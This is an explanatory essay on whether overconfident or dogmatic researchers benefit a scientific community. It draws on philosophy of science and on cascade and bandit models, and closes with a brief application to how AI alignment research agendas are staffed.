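# Whether overconfident researchers help a scientific community, and what follows for AI alignment research

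## What overconfidence is and how it could help a research community

Overconfidence means rating one's own chances, standing or certainty higher than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have mostly treated it as a fault. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman saying it is the thing he would eliminate if he had a magic wand. But some philosophers and economists argue that a research community can do better when a few of its members are overconfident, because sensible people who share the same evidence tend to make the same choice.

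Suppose ten well-informed researchers can each join one of two research agendas, A and B, which have different methods and different accounts of how they would succeed. The researchers have read the same papers and agree that A is more likely to work. Each wants to be on the agenda that works, so all ten join A and nobody tests B. If A fails, the group has no results on an alternative.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) tells a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray crystallography gives each chemist a better chance than guesswork and model-building, so all of them, being rational, choose crystallography. The story ends with the chemists "still working on the problem," because only model-builders could have found the answer.

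Kitcher also modeled the puzzle mathematically. In one version, n people working on a method give it a chance of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance it would have with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly its chance rises as people join. Suppose p is 40% for agenda A and 30% for agenda B, k is 0.3 for both, and, as Kitcher assumed for simplicity, the two cannot both succeed. The group's chance of an answer is 38% if all ten researchers work on A and 54% if five work on each. The tenth person on A adds less than one percentage point and would add almost eight on B, but she has no reason to move if she considers only which agenda is more likely to succeed.

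Suppose one of the ten overrates B and puts its p at 60%. She joins B because she thinks it is the better bet, and her mistake raises the group's chance from 38% to 45%. If all ten made the same mistake, they would all join B, and the chance would fall to 29%.

The claim under study generalises from the case of the lone enthusiast. It is a chain of four steps:

1. Overconfidence changes what people work on.
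2. This widens exploration, which means testing options that do not look best at present in order to learn about them.
3. Wider exploration makes the group likelier to find the truth.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A researcher with an inflated view of B may still work on A because that is where the jobs are. Researchers may be overconfident about the agenda that is already most popular and crowd it further. The group may solve an easy problem however its members divide themselves between agendas. Overconfidence can also do a lot of harm, since people spend years on the worse agenda and may keep defending it after the evidence has turned against it. In The Conversation's *Intellectual humility is a key ingredient for scientific progress*, a former editor of the journal *Philosophy of Science* argues, against the background of the upheaval that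 relativity and quantum mechanics brought to physics, that humility serves science better than overconfidence.

### Credence, calibration and the forms of overconfidence

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as "agenda B will work". A person is calibrated when her credences match how often such claims turn out true. If she gives 80% to each of ten claims, she is calibrated at that level if eight are true and overconfident if only six are. Dorst describes a test in which 200 people guessed which of two American cities is larger and said how sure they were. Their average confidence was 75%, but they got only 45% of the answers right.

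A bad score of this kind does not prove that anyone reasoned badly, and Dorst's main argument is that psychologists have been too quick to infer that it does. In one of his examples, an urn holds 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones. Someone draws one coin and will toss it ten times. The rational credence in heads is 60% for every toss, but the tosses will come out either all heads or all tails, so the share of heads cannot match 60%. A scientist's predictions about her agenda often depend on one shared assumption in the same way. If that assumption is false, the predictions fail together, which may look like gross overconfidence but be closer to a single piece of bad luck. One failed agenda is therefore weak evidence about whether its supporters believed in it too strongly.

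Overconfidence comes in several forms, and Moore and Healy complained in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had conflated three of them. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, past or future, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly believing oneself better than others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, whether or not the estimate is too high. Experimenters test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

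The city test cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. It has only two possible answers, so being too sure of having picked the right city is an instance of both. Moore and Healy found that most studies of overestimation had this design.

Overestimation and overplacement also tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both guesses shift towards what they expected beforehand, and the guess about others shifts further. Someone who expected five out of ten on a quiz but scored two might guess three for herself and four for the others.

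The effect depends on which form of overconfidence the ten researchers have. Overestimation moves a researcher to B only if she overestimates her chances on B in particular, because someone who expects to do brilliantly on either agenda has no reason to leave A. Overplacement could move her if she accepts that most people fail at B but thinks she is an exception. Overprecision about which agenda is better will more likely keep her on her current one, which in this group is A. If research resembles a hard quiz, Moore and Healy's pattern suggests that scientists will overrate their odds but rank themselves below their colleagues, which probably wouldn't encourage them to strike out alone. This extrapolates from trivia questions, though, and people who choose their own problems may well differ.

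### Stubbornness, boldness and disagreement

Stubbornness is changing one's view less than the evidence calls for, and a researcher can be stubborn without overestimating anything. Suppose two researchers both put a method's success rate at 50%. The first holds her view as weakly as if she had seen two successes and two failures, and the second as firmly as if she had seen 200 of each. Both then watch the method succeed in 8 of 12 trials. By the standard rule for updating such beliefs, the first moves to about 63% and the second to just over 50%. If the second really has seen 400 trials, she is right to barely move. If she has seen only four, she is stubborn and also overprecise, but she never overestimated the method. Simulations, including those by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, often represent stubbornness as a strong starting belief like hers.

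Boldness is about how a researcher acts. A researcher can correctly give B a 10% chance and still spend five years on it because nobody else will. Philosophers distinguish believing an idea from pursuing it, which means working on it. Kitcher considered whether this distinction solves the puzzle, since everyone could believe in A while some pursue B, but he thought it was not enough by itself. A scientist who wants true beliefs for herself should work on the theory most likely to be true. Working on the other theory makes sense only if she considers what the rest of the community is doing and cares whether the community succeeds.

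The same dispute has run on the internet forum LessWrong. The post *Individual vs group epistemic rationality* argues that a group sometimes does better when its members' confidence varies around the level that would be rational for each of them. A commenter replied that a rational agent can take any action that flawed beliefs lead an irrational agent to take, but do so because it is the best action. The reply seems logically right, but it leaves open whether real people will spend years on an idea they think will probably fail. Much of the case for overconfidence depends on their being unwilling to.

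Researchers can disagree without being overconfident. If two researchers have seen different evidence, one can put B at 30% and the other at 50%, and both can be calibrated over their careers. Researchers can also explore without disagreeing. In the simulation study *The mix matters*, conciliation (moving one's view towards those of one's peers) harmed the group's inquiry only when the simulated scientists always pursued whichever hypothesis they thought most likely to be true.

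### Exploration and the bandit problem

Always pursuing the most likely hypothesis is exploitation, which means using the option that looks best now. Exploration gives up some immediate return to gain information. The standard model of this trade-off is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown success rates and learns about a machine only by playing it.

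Say machine A pays out 50% of the time and machine B 60%, and the gambler knows neither figure. She tries each five times. A pays three times and B, by bad luck, only once. (B pays once or not at all in about 9% of such trials.) She sensibly switches to A for good. As she keeps playing A, her estimate of it falls from 60% to around 50%. That is still above the 20% she recorded for B, so she never goes back to B, and only playing B could correct her estimate of it.

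Gamblers who watch each other's machines have more data, but they can still give up on a good machine too early. If they all see B's bad start, they may all drop it, much as medical researchers largely gave up on a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers for decades after one influential negative study. Each gambler is also tempted to leave exploring to others, since she learns from her neighbours' plays without paying for them.

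In a bandit problem, unlike in the ten researchers' case, people don't know the odds and are trying to learn them. Kitcher's arithmetic treats the odds as known, and splitting the group is a hedge that is worth having even if nobody learns anything about either agenda until one of them succeeds. In a bandit problem, an overconfident person who keeps playing B also produces evidence that could show the others they were wrong about B, but only if they follow her results and can understand them.

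If B really is worse, she also has to stop eventually, or at least the group has to stop following her. This is why researchers are interested in transient diversity, a term that *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* credits to Zollman. In transient diversity, a community tries rival theories side by side for long enough to identify the best one, and then converges on it. The group settles on A by accident if it has too little variety, and never settles if it has too much for too long. Overconfidence is one of many possible sources of this variety. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* presents several mechanisms that appear to work in this way, including people's inertia in changing what they do, noise in what they pass on to each other, and sparse networks in which each person hears from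 only a few others. A finding that variety helps a group therefore doesn't by itself show that overconfidence does.

### AI alignment research

People have asked whether any of this applies to AI alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and reports that investment in making AI more capable continues to outpace work on safety. The field has many agendas and no settled way to rank them. The survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of the research group Arb, counts work as one agenda when it shares methods or aims, or when it is connected more by its leaders and collaborators. One agenda tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a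 model. Another, called debate, has AI systems argue with each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. The survey lists six outputs from debate for the year. The largest agenda, which the survey calls iterative alignment, adjusts models by optimising their output, and the survey's rough estimate is that more than 500 people work on it full-time. An earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, recalls warnings that the field was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it had no agreed framework, and adds that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since. With some agendas crowded, others thinly staffed and nobody sure which will work, alignment looks much like the ten researchers' problem. This raises the question of whether a neglected agenda needs someone who believes in it more than the evidence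 allows, and whose advocacy and effort keep it going. The risk is that such a person may also persuade others that an AI system is safe when it is not.

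## Philosophers' defences of dogmatism in science

Philosophers of science argued about whether research needs dogmatic people well before anyone studied the question with simulations. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) collects the best-known exchange, which began at a London symposium in 1965. Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend disagreed there about much, but each found some use for dogmatism.

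Philosophers who defended dogmatism in science did not all mean the same thing by it. Dogmatism can mean overconfidence in a theory, stubbornness about giving it up, or simply continuing to work on it after others have stopped.

### Popper on defending a theory before dropping it

Popper is best known for the view that scientists should try to refute their theories, but he also wrote in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play." When critics first attack a theory, nobody knows how much it can explain. Its supporters find out by answering the critics, for instance by working out new consequences of the theory or by showing that a contrary experiment was faulty. If they give in at the first objection, the community may discard a good theory without learning what it could do. Some scientists should therefore resist criticism for a while.

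Stubborn defenders of an old theory may also help its rivals. Peters's *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science* quotes a later essay in which Popper argued that new theories can only "show their mettle" against old ones that people defend tenaciously.

This argument defends slow revision, within limits. It doesn't require the defender to be wrong about her chances, since someone who gave the theory a one in five chance could answer its critics just as well if she were willing to put in the time. Popper did not say how long she should hold out, and Lakatos noticed that Popper's position had shifted. In 1934 Popper condemned scientists who protect a theory by questioning the experiments against it, but by 1940 he was praising those who stick to a theory for as long as possible.

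Popper also thought it dangerous to science for a whole field to share one dogma. He wanted competing theories, each with its own defenders, and thought that the study of matter had worked like this since antiquity.

### Kuhn on shared commitment and on disagreement

Kuhn defended that kind of shared commitment in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963). He began with scientists' training, which relies mostly on textbooks that teach the accepted theory and its solved problems and leave out the old disputes. He thought this was useful because nature is too complex to explore at random, so researchers need a theory to judge which facts matter. If they take the theory for granted, they can work for years on small puzzles and build special equipment for them, which few people would do while the foundations were in dispute. They also come to have precise expectations, so they notice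 when nature doesn't meet them. If their best efforts keep failing, they have to look for a new theory, so in Kuhn's account their commitment to the old theory eventually leads to its overthrow.

Of the four, Kuhn comes closest to defending strong belief, because a scientist who doubted that her puzzle had a solution would probably not spend years on it. But Schindler, in *Normal Science*, argues that Kuhn was not defending dogmatism. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) never applies the word "dogmatism" to "normal science", his term for routine research within an accepted theory, and Schindler reads the apparent exceptions in his other writings as remarks about how students learn. On this reading, working scientists have good reason to be committed to their theory, because it has solved many problems and nobody has a better one. Every theory also has unsolved problems,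 so a scientist who dropped a theory whenever she met one would soon have no theory to work with. If Schindler is right, these scientists are neither overconfident nor stubborn.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had made a similar distinction at the symposium, using Newton's two main books. He argued that physicists between 1700 and 1880 were reasonable to start from the dynamics of the *Principia*, since it was the best framework they had and they could always challenge it. He reserved the word "dogma" for cases where people kept Newton's particle theory of light out of respect for Newton when a rival theory had equal experimental support.

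In his reply to his critics, Kuhn recommended commitment only for fields that already have a theory whose predictions consistently succeed for some range of phenomena. People who cite him for the benefits of dogma tend to leave this restriction out. In what he called proto-sciences, such as chemistry before the mid-eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his day, he thought Popper's strategy of constant criticism was the best available. If the warnings that AI alignment is "pre-paradigmatic" are right, Kuhn's case for commitment does not apply to it.

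Kuhn had a second argument, which doesn't need a shared dogma. In "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", an essay in his 1977 collection *The Essential Tension*, he listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can care about all five and still choose differently, because they weigh them differently. Suppose they all followed one exact rule instead. A new theory usually starts with less support than the old one, so if the rule were strict, nobody would work on the new theory and develop it far enough to satisfy the rule. If the rule were lax, everyone would leave the old theory as soon as an attractive rival appeared, without finding out whether the old one could match it. Under either rule everyone would switch at the same moment, which is the same problem the ten researchers had, except that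 they shared an estimate rather than a rule.

Kuhn made the same point about crises in his reply to his critics, where he suggested that scientists' disagreement over whether a theory has broken down may be "what saves their profession." Most judgements that a theory has broken down are wrong, he wrote, so it helps if some scientists ignore them and show how the theory can handle the trouble. A few are right, so it also helps if some scientists act on them.

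Kuhn's argument defends variety in judgement. It doesn't require any scientist to hold a false belief or respond too slowly to evidence, since there may be no uniquely correct way to trade simplicity against accuracy. Some philosophers think the argument leaves too much to taste. The University of Pittsburgh notes *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011) raise the charge that theory choice, as Kuhn describes it, has no grounding in fact, and call his essay deeply flawed.

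### Lakatos and Feyerabend on persistence through failure

Lakatos thought philosophers should judge research programmes, which are series of theories built around a fixed "hard core". A programme is close to what alignment researchers call an agenda. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Newtonians had agreed in advance not to blame the core when a prediction failed. Instead, they changed the surrounding assumptions, such as those about the shape of the planets or the way the atmosphere bends light.

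Newton's work shows why this could be sensible. He first modelled a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. His third law rules that out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave them size, let them spin, and finally let them pull on one another. Lakatos concluded that Newton must have known his first models were false. Newton would have learned nothing new from an observation that contradicted one of them, and he would have been foolish to stop because of it.

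Lakatos defends continued work on a programme. He defined rejecting a programme as "the decision to cease working on it." A scientist can keep working on a programme without believing its current theory, and perhaps without much confidence in its core.

His example of the nerve this can take was the idea that electrons spin. Ralph Kronig thought of it first but did not publish it, because he considered it inadmissible. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit published it in 1925 and admitted in a footnote that the electron's surface would have to move faster than light. Physicists still use electron spin, though they no longer picture a rotating surface. Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit could see the flaw as well as Kronig could, so publishing looks more like boldness than overconfidence.

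Lakatos thought there were limits to when people should persist. A programme is progressing if its new versions predict new facts and the predictions come true at least occasionally, and degenerating if its supporters only patch it after each failure. Even then, they may continue until a rival explains everything the programme explained and predicts more. Young programmes deserve particular patience. The kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of atoms, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades, then overtook it in 1905 by explaining the random jiggling of particles in a liquid. Lakatos even saw some merit in "at least some people" staying with a programme until it is exhausted.

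These verdicts come late. Scientists did not generally accept Kepler's elliptical orbits as decisive evidence for Newton against Descartes until about a hundred years after Newton had claimed them as such. A scientist in a struggling programme can't use Lakatos's standard to tell whether she is right but early, or wrong, and the standard allows her to carry on in either case.

Feyerabend's version is the principle of tenacity, which holds that scientists should choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even if it runs into considerable difficulties. One reason he gave is that theories can improve, and may later explain what they could not explain at first. Another is that experiments can mislead. Physicists took about 25 years to explain away Dayton Miller's repetition of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which seemed to go against Einstein. Feyerabend also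 argued that testing a theory usually means relying on other sciences, which may be out of date. Copernicus's astronomy depended on telescopes for much of its evidence, but nobody could expect a good theory of telescopic vision to be developed at the same time.

The problem with tenacity is that a scientist who may always discount awkward facts can keep her theory forever. Feyerabend's solution was to pair it with a principle of proliferation, under which scientists keep inventing alternatives. A rival theory makes the old one's difficulties stand out and offers a way to solve them. Tenacity then becomes a reason to adopt the rival, which is now the more promising theory. He thought that physics had worked this way in the nineteenth century, when conflicts between mechanics, the theory of heat and the theory of electromagnetism brought down classical physics.

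This argument defends slow revision and continued work, but only in a community with several tenacious camps. A single camp would be Kuhn's ruling dogma, which Feyerabend attacked. He pointed out that Kuhn himself had said alternatives magnify a theory's problems, and asked why scientists should then wait for a crisis before developing any.

All four philosophers give reasons for somebody to persist with a theory, but none shows that she has to overrate it to do so. That conclusion also requires the premise that people seldom persist with ideas they consider unlikely.

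### Individual vices as collective virtues

Later writers defended biased scientists more directly. David Hull's *Science as a Process* (1988) described scientists as competitors for credit who rarely try to refute their own ideas. Hull thought this did little harm, because the objectivity that matters belongs mainly to the community. A scientist's rivals will try to refute those ideas, and scientists who build on a result have a strong reason to expose it if it is false.

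Miriam Solomon argued similarly in the 1990s, drawing on cases that included the dispute over continental drift. If each of several theories explains something its rivals can't, it is rational for the community to spread its effort across them, and scientists who each favour their own theory will tend to do this. Solomon therefore judged scientists' rationality by how the group distributed its effort, and accepted that biased thinking could contribute to a good distribution.

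Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks named the general idea in *The Independence Thesis* (2011). The thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals can form a rational one. Kitcher's chemists, who all sensibly choose crystallography, illustrate the first case. A hypothetical example of the second is three doctors who each insist on using a favourite treatment until a colleague's has a clearly better record. A doctor like this, working alone, would never try anything else. But if the three have different favourites and share their results, they test all three treatments and can then settle on the best. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks proved in a formal model that both cases are possible, but they did not prove how often either happens, or that overconfidence is usually the vice that helps.

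Paul Smart called the second half "Mandevillian intelligence" in 2018, after Bernard Mandeville, whose 1705 poem *The Grumbling Hive* described a beehive that prospered because of its members' vices. The label covers very different cases. In *Knowledge From Vice* (2020), Neil Levy and Mark Alfano argued that much human know-how survives because people copy others without checking the reasons, which in an individual looks like credulity. But copying makes people more alike, while overconfidence is supposed to help by keeping them different. Levy and Alfano's case therefore supports the independence thesis but not the claim that overconfident researchers help their community.

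The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed a mechanism that could do so. They argued that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge the arguments others use to persuade them. That would explain why people are lazy and biased when they argue for their own views but fairly good at finding faults in someone else's. This laziness also saves effort, since there's no point in answering objections that nobody will raise.

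Peters describes an experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues in which people gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then assessed arguments supposedly written by others. One of these was their own, and about half the participants didn't notice. Of those who didn't, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was invalid. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for one's own view and to discount evidence against it, may therefore do less damage in a group, where other people usually check each person's arguments.

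Peters applies this to science by imagining five scientists who have four weeks to decide between five explanations of the origin of life. Each favours a different one. Peters thinks they would do better to argue for their favourites, attack the others and then choose the explanation that best survives than to all assess the five impartially. A biased scientist who meets evidence against their favourite will first ask whether some supporting assumption is at fault, whereas an impartial one may drop the explanation straight away. After four weeks the group has a stronger case for each explanation and better-tested objections.

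This argument has an advantage over Solomon's because it doesn't rely only on bias spreading scientists across theories, which rewards might do just as well. Peters replies that bias also makes people investigate more deeply and avoids the need for rewards, which can weaken people's own interest in a task. This is plausible, but the supporting experiments mostly used short reasoning problems and simple tasks. The example also conveniently assumes that each of the five scientists favours a different explanation. If four of them favoured the same one, their bias would deepen the search there and leave the other explanations with hardly anyone to defend them.

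### The need for working criticism

A group can benefit from its members' biases only if other people criticise them and the criticism has some effect. Hull's scientists need rivals with the means to check their results. Mercier and Sperber's arguers need an audience that will accept a good argument. Peters's argument depends on varied opinions, plenty of criticism and a roughly equal distribution of power and resources, and Peters accepts that real science often lacks these conditions. When a drug company can fund the research it likes and suppress inconvenient results, its bias has no obvious public benefit.

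Philosophers can still disagree about how open each scientist has to be. Helen Longino, who also locates objectivity in the community, asks every member to take up criticism and respond to it. Peters distinguishes two ways of responding. A scientist may answer her critics and improve her arguments without ever considering giving up her view, or she may seriously consider giving it up. Peters argues that a community can benefit from some members who respond only in the first way, since their critics still force them to produce better arguments.

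It is less clear how many dogmatic members a scientific community can tolerate. Peters says that most scientists, or the group as a whole, must be ready to change their conclusions, but elsewhere says that a flexible group could consist mostly of dogmatic individuals. It is hard to see how such a group could change its conclusions except through newcomers. Feyerabend cites Max Planck's remark that old theories disappear because their defenders die out, but correcting mistakes this way is slow.

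The effect of dogmatism also depends on which side the dogmatists are on. Peters discusses the long neglect of the bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers. A few more stubborn supporters of that explanation might have kept the work going. But supporters of the rival explanation, excess acid, were already stubborn and helped the mistake persist. Encouraging scientists in general to be dogmatic would have reached both groups, and the acid group was far larger.

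### The case for humility

The essay in The Conversation that argues for intellectual humility also considers the case for dogmatism. One example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor who was right about the need for hygiene in hospitals but faced severe opposition to his campaign and ended up in a mental asylum. Perhaps medicine needed someone that committed. The essay compares him with the physicist Lord Kelvin, who said in 1902 that he saw no hope for the aeroplane, a little over a year before the Wright brothers flew. Albert Michelson, another leading physicist, had judged a few years earlier that most of the grand principles of physics were probably in place. Both physicists were overconfident about existing scientific knowledge, and such confidence discourages exploration.

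The essay argues that humility doesn't require doubt. A humble scientist can pursue strong commitments vigorously, provided she recognises that she could be wrong and welcomes people who think she is. She would tolerate research that looks crackpot to her. On this view, a community can have all the persistence that Popper and Lakatos wanted with less of the harm. The essay also argues that a community can't rely on the scientific process to correct the mistakes of its overconfident members. Doctors took a long time to accept Semmelweis's ideas, and phrenology, which claimed to read character from the skull, lost its standing partly for social reasons.

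Defenders of bias can reply that this asks too much of people. If Peters is right, scientists who care less about an idea search less hard for evidence in its favour and drop it sooner. Humble scientists may care less in practice, even if the definition of humility doesn't require it. This is a psychological claim, and neither side offers much evidence from research careers to settle it.

Separating openness from calibration removes some of the disagreement. A researcher might put her agenda's chances at 60% when the evidence supports 30%, and still listen carefully to critics and want rival agendas to be funded. She is overconfident by the definition used here but humble by the essay's. The arguments of Peters and Solomon could allow for researchers like her, but not easily for a community where the people who control posts and funding lack humility. Semmelweis, for example, had enough conviction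 but needed colleagues who thought he might be right.

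## Mathematical models in which one overconfident person helps the rest

Economists and computer scientists have built models in which a community does better because some of its members misjudge the evidence. The models are far simpler than any real science, but they let a reader work out who benefits from the mistake, who is harmed by it and how big it has to be to help the community.

### An idea that nobody will check

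Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Individual vs group epistemic rationality* starts from the point that scientific knowledge is a public good. Everyone can use it, whoever did the work, so each person has too little reason to produce it. In the comments, Dai imagines 100 rational people who all think an idea is 99% likely to be true. Any one of them could spend $1 looking for a flaw and would find it if it existed. Knowing about a flaw would be worth $10 to each of the 100.

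Suppose a search costs $1, and a calibrated person sees a 1% chance that it will gain her $10. The search is worth only $0.10 to her, so she won't pay for it. The others reason the same way and nobody searches, although the search would be worth $10 to the group. If one person wrongly puts the idea at 80%, she expects to gain more than $1, so she pays and does the work.

Her mistake costs her 90 cents on average, and each of the other 99 people gains 10 cents, so the group gains $9 overall. The mistake has to be fairly large, because she would still have declined to pay for the search if she had given the idea a 95% probability. It also has to be rare, because if all 100 people gave the idea an 80% probability and each paid for a separate search, the group would spend $100 to gain $10.

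She doubts a popular idea too much, which is overconfidence only in the sense that she overestimates the chance that her own work will pay off. Dai thinks errors in both directions can be useful, since people who believe too strongly in a new idea will work out its applications and people who doubt it too much will look for its flaws.

Several commenters suggested ways for calibrated people to get the same result. Each could roll a die and do the search if it came up one, or they could take turns. Dai's example excludes these solutions by assuming "large transaction costs", meaning that the 100 people can't easily make and enforce agreements. Even rolling dice requires an agreement because, as one commenter pointed out, a person would accept the risk of having to do the work only if the others accepted it too. For example, if everyone rolls a 100-sided die, there is a 63% chance that somebody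 searches, and each person gains about 5 cents on average. But someone who secretly skips her roll saves a cent on average and gives up less than a twentieth of a cent.

The false belief is therefore useful only if people are selfish and can't coordinate. Someone who cared about the whole group would pay $1 for the group to gain an expected $10, even without the false belief, and a $1 reward would persuade a selfish person to do the same. Another commenter wrote that "We actually can coordinate," and the assumption that researchers can't is a strong one, because research communities have funders, supervisors and journals.

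Dai has a second argument, which applies to altruists too. People tend to judge the logic of an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If everyone looking for a flaw is 99.9% sure there isn't one, they may search poorly. Extra doubt would then improve the search as well as motivate it. One commenter wondered whether scientists could confine the doubt to the search for flaws, and another compared this with courts, where lawyers argue for each side and someone else decides.

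### How an information cascade starts

In Dai's example, everyone has the same evidence. A community can also go wrong when each person has her own evidence. In an information cascade, each person ignores it and copies earlier choices, so the group stops learning.

Suppose researchers choose one after another between agendas A and B. Exactly one agenda is right, and at the start each has a 50% chance of being the right one. Before choosing, each researcher runs a pilot study, which points to the right agenda 70% of the time. Later researchers see which agenda she chose but not her pilot's result.

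1. The first researcher follows her pilot. Say she chooses A.
2. The second researcher can tell that the first pilot favoured A. If her own pilot agrees, she chooses A. If it favours B, the two pilots cancel out and she tosses a coin. Say she also ends up with A.
3. The third researcher knows that the first pilot favoured A and that the second probably did, which makes A 75% likely. If her own pilot favours B, A is still 57% likely, so she chooses A whatever her pilot found.
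4. The fourth researcher realises this and learns nothing from the third one's choice. She is in the same position as the third researcher was, so she also chooses A, and so does everyone after her.

The first two researchers have a 79% chance of making the same choice and starting a cascade straight away. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance that a large community settles on the right option as p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], where p is the probability that each person's evidence is right. For p = 70%, the chance is 75%, hardly better than the 70% that a researcher would get by ignoring everyone else. If the researchers could see one another's pilot results, they would eventually be almost certain of the right answer.

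Each researcher makes the best choice for herself, but once the cascade has started, the others learn nothing from her choice. Cascades are also fragile. If someone published a single pilot favouring B, the probability that A is better would fall from 75% to 57%, and the next researcher would again have reason to follow her own pilot.

### Entrepreneurs who ignore the herd

An overconfident researcher can have the same effect as a published pilot. In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, Bernardo and Welch (2001) added "entrepreneurs" to the cascade model. These are people who overrate the accuracy of their own evidence, a form of overconfidence called overprecision. An entrepreneur whose pilot favours B may choose B when everyone else has chosen A, and later researchers can then infer what her pilot found.

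In Bernardo and Welch's model, overconfident people, called entrepreneurs, go against the herd. Everyone who comes after an entrepreneur gains, but the herd is right more often than she is, so entrepreneurs "die more frequently" than other people. Bernardo and Welch argue that overconfidence persists because groups with some entrepreneurs do better, even though the entrepreneurs themselves do worse. The best share of entrepreneurs depends on the model's assumptions about the size of the group, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how accurate people's evidence is.

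Sometimes a very small amount of overconfidence is enough to help. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a second researcher who slightly overrates her own pilot, as her colleagues know. When her pilot conflicts with the first researcher's choice, she follows it instead of tossing a coin, so her choice always reveals her pilot's result. If each pilot is right 70% of the time, this raises the chance that the community settles on the right agenda from 75% to 81%. She loses nothing, since the evidence was evenly balanced. But a calibrated person could do the same, and if all the researchers were calibrated and agreed to follow their own pilots in a tie, the chance would be 84%.

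Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018) explain in *How fragile are information cascades?* that Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs can be modestly overconfident, giving some weight to other people's choices, or extremely overconfident, giving them none. Modestly overconfident entrepreneurs may not break a cascade that has already started, so the community can still get stuck on the wrong option permanently.

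Suppose an entrepreneur's pilot is right 70% of the time, but she treats it as if it were right 90% of the time, and the others know this. After two choices of A, A is 75% likely to be right, so she would still choose B if her pilot favoured it. If she chooses A, her colleagues learn that her pilot favoured A, and the probability that A is right rises to 88%. If another entrepreneur also chooses A, it rises to 94%. From then on, the evidence from earlier choices outweighs even an entrepreneur's inflated view of her pilot, so she would choose A whatever it found. The community's chance of being wrong is then 6%, down from 25%, but it will never find out whether it is wrong.

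Extreme entrepreneurs follow only their own evidence, so they never stop revealing it, and the community eventually learns the truth. Peres and colleagues worked out how common such people should be. In their model, everyone knows how likely each newcomer is to be an extreme entrepreneur, but nobody knows who the extreme entrepreneurs are. Everyone else can still detect a wrong herd by counting dissenters. If pilots are right 70% of the time, about 70% of extreme entrepreneurs will dissent from a wrong herd, but only 30% will dissent from a right one.

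If one in ten newcomers ignored the herd and followed their own pilot, at least 3% of choices would always be wrong, because 30% of pilots are wrong. If such people became rare too quickly, there would eventually be a last one, and if the herd was still wrong after her choice, it would stay wrong forever. Peres and colleagues prove that the best policy in the long run is for the chance that the t-th person ignores the herd to fall in proportion to 1/t. The chance that the t-th person chooses wrongly then falls at the same rate.

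If pilots are right 70% of the time, their formula says that the t-th person should ignore the herd with a probability of about 24/t. Roughly the first 24 people should all follow their own evidence, but by the thousandth person only about one newcomer in 40 should. That adds up to about 110 people following their own evidence among the first 1,000, and only about 55 more among the next 9,000. The formula is exact only in the limit of large groups, so the figures for small groups are rough, but they suggest that a new field can use many more such people than an established one.

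The people who ignore the herd don't have to be overconfident. Peres and colleagues mention related work in which the first few people act as "guinea pigs", who have to follow their own evidence whatever they believe. The best number of guinea pigs also grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Overconfidence is one reason someone might ignore a herd, and some people in laboratory cascades do seem to put too much weight on their own evidence. But instructing people to follow their own evidence would work just as well if they obeyed.

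An overconfident person can also start a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if people believe the first researcher has slightly better evidence than they do, the second will copy her and so will everyone else, leaving the whole community relying on her evidence alone. If her colleagues mistake her confidence for expertise, the community has only a 70% chance of being right, compared with 75% without her. The overconfident entrepreneurs in Bernardo and Welch's model help partly because everyone knows who they are and can allow for their bias. Colleagues who can't tell confidence from knowledge may not be able to correct for it.

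### Researchers who underrate their colleagues

People can also give their own evidence too much weight because they underestimate everyone else's. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) call this condescension in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*. The researchers in their model judge their own evidence correctly but believe other people's is weaker than it is. Condescension is closest to overplacement.

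In this model, some researchers have much stronger evidence than others, and there is no limit to how strong it can be. A wrong herd can't last forever among calibrated people, because somebody will eventually have strong enough evidence to leave it. But this can take so long that the expected number of wrong choices is infinite. Arieli and colleagues call learning efficient if this number is finite.

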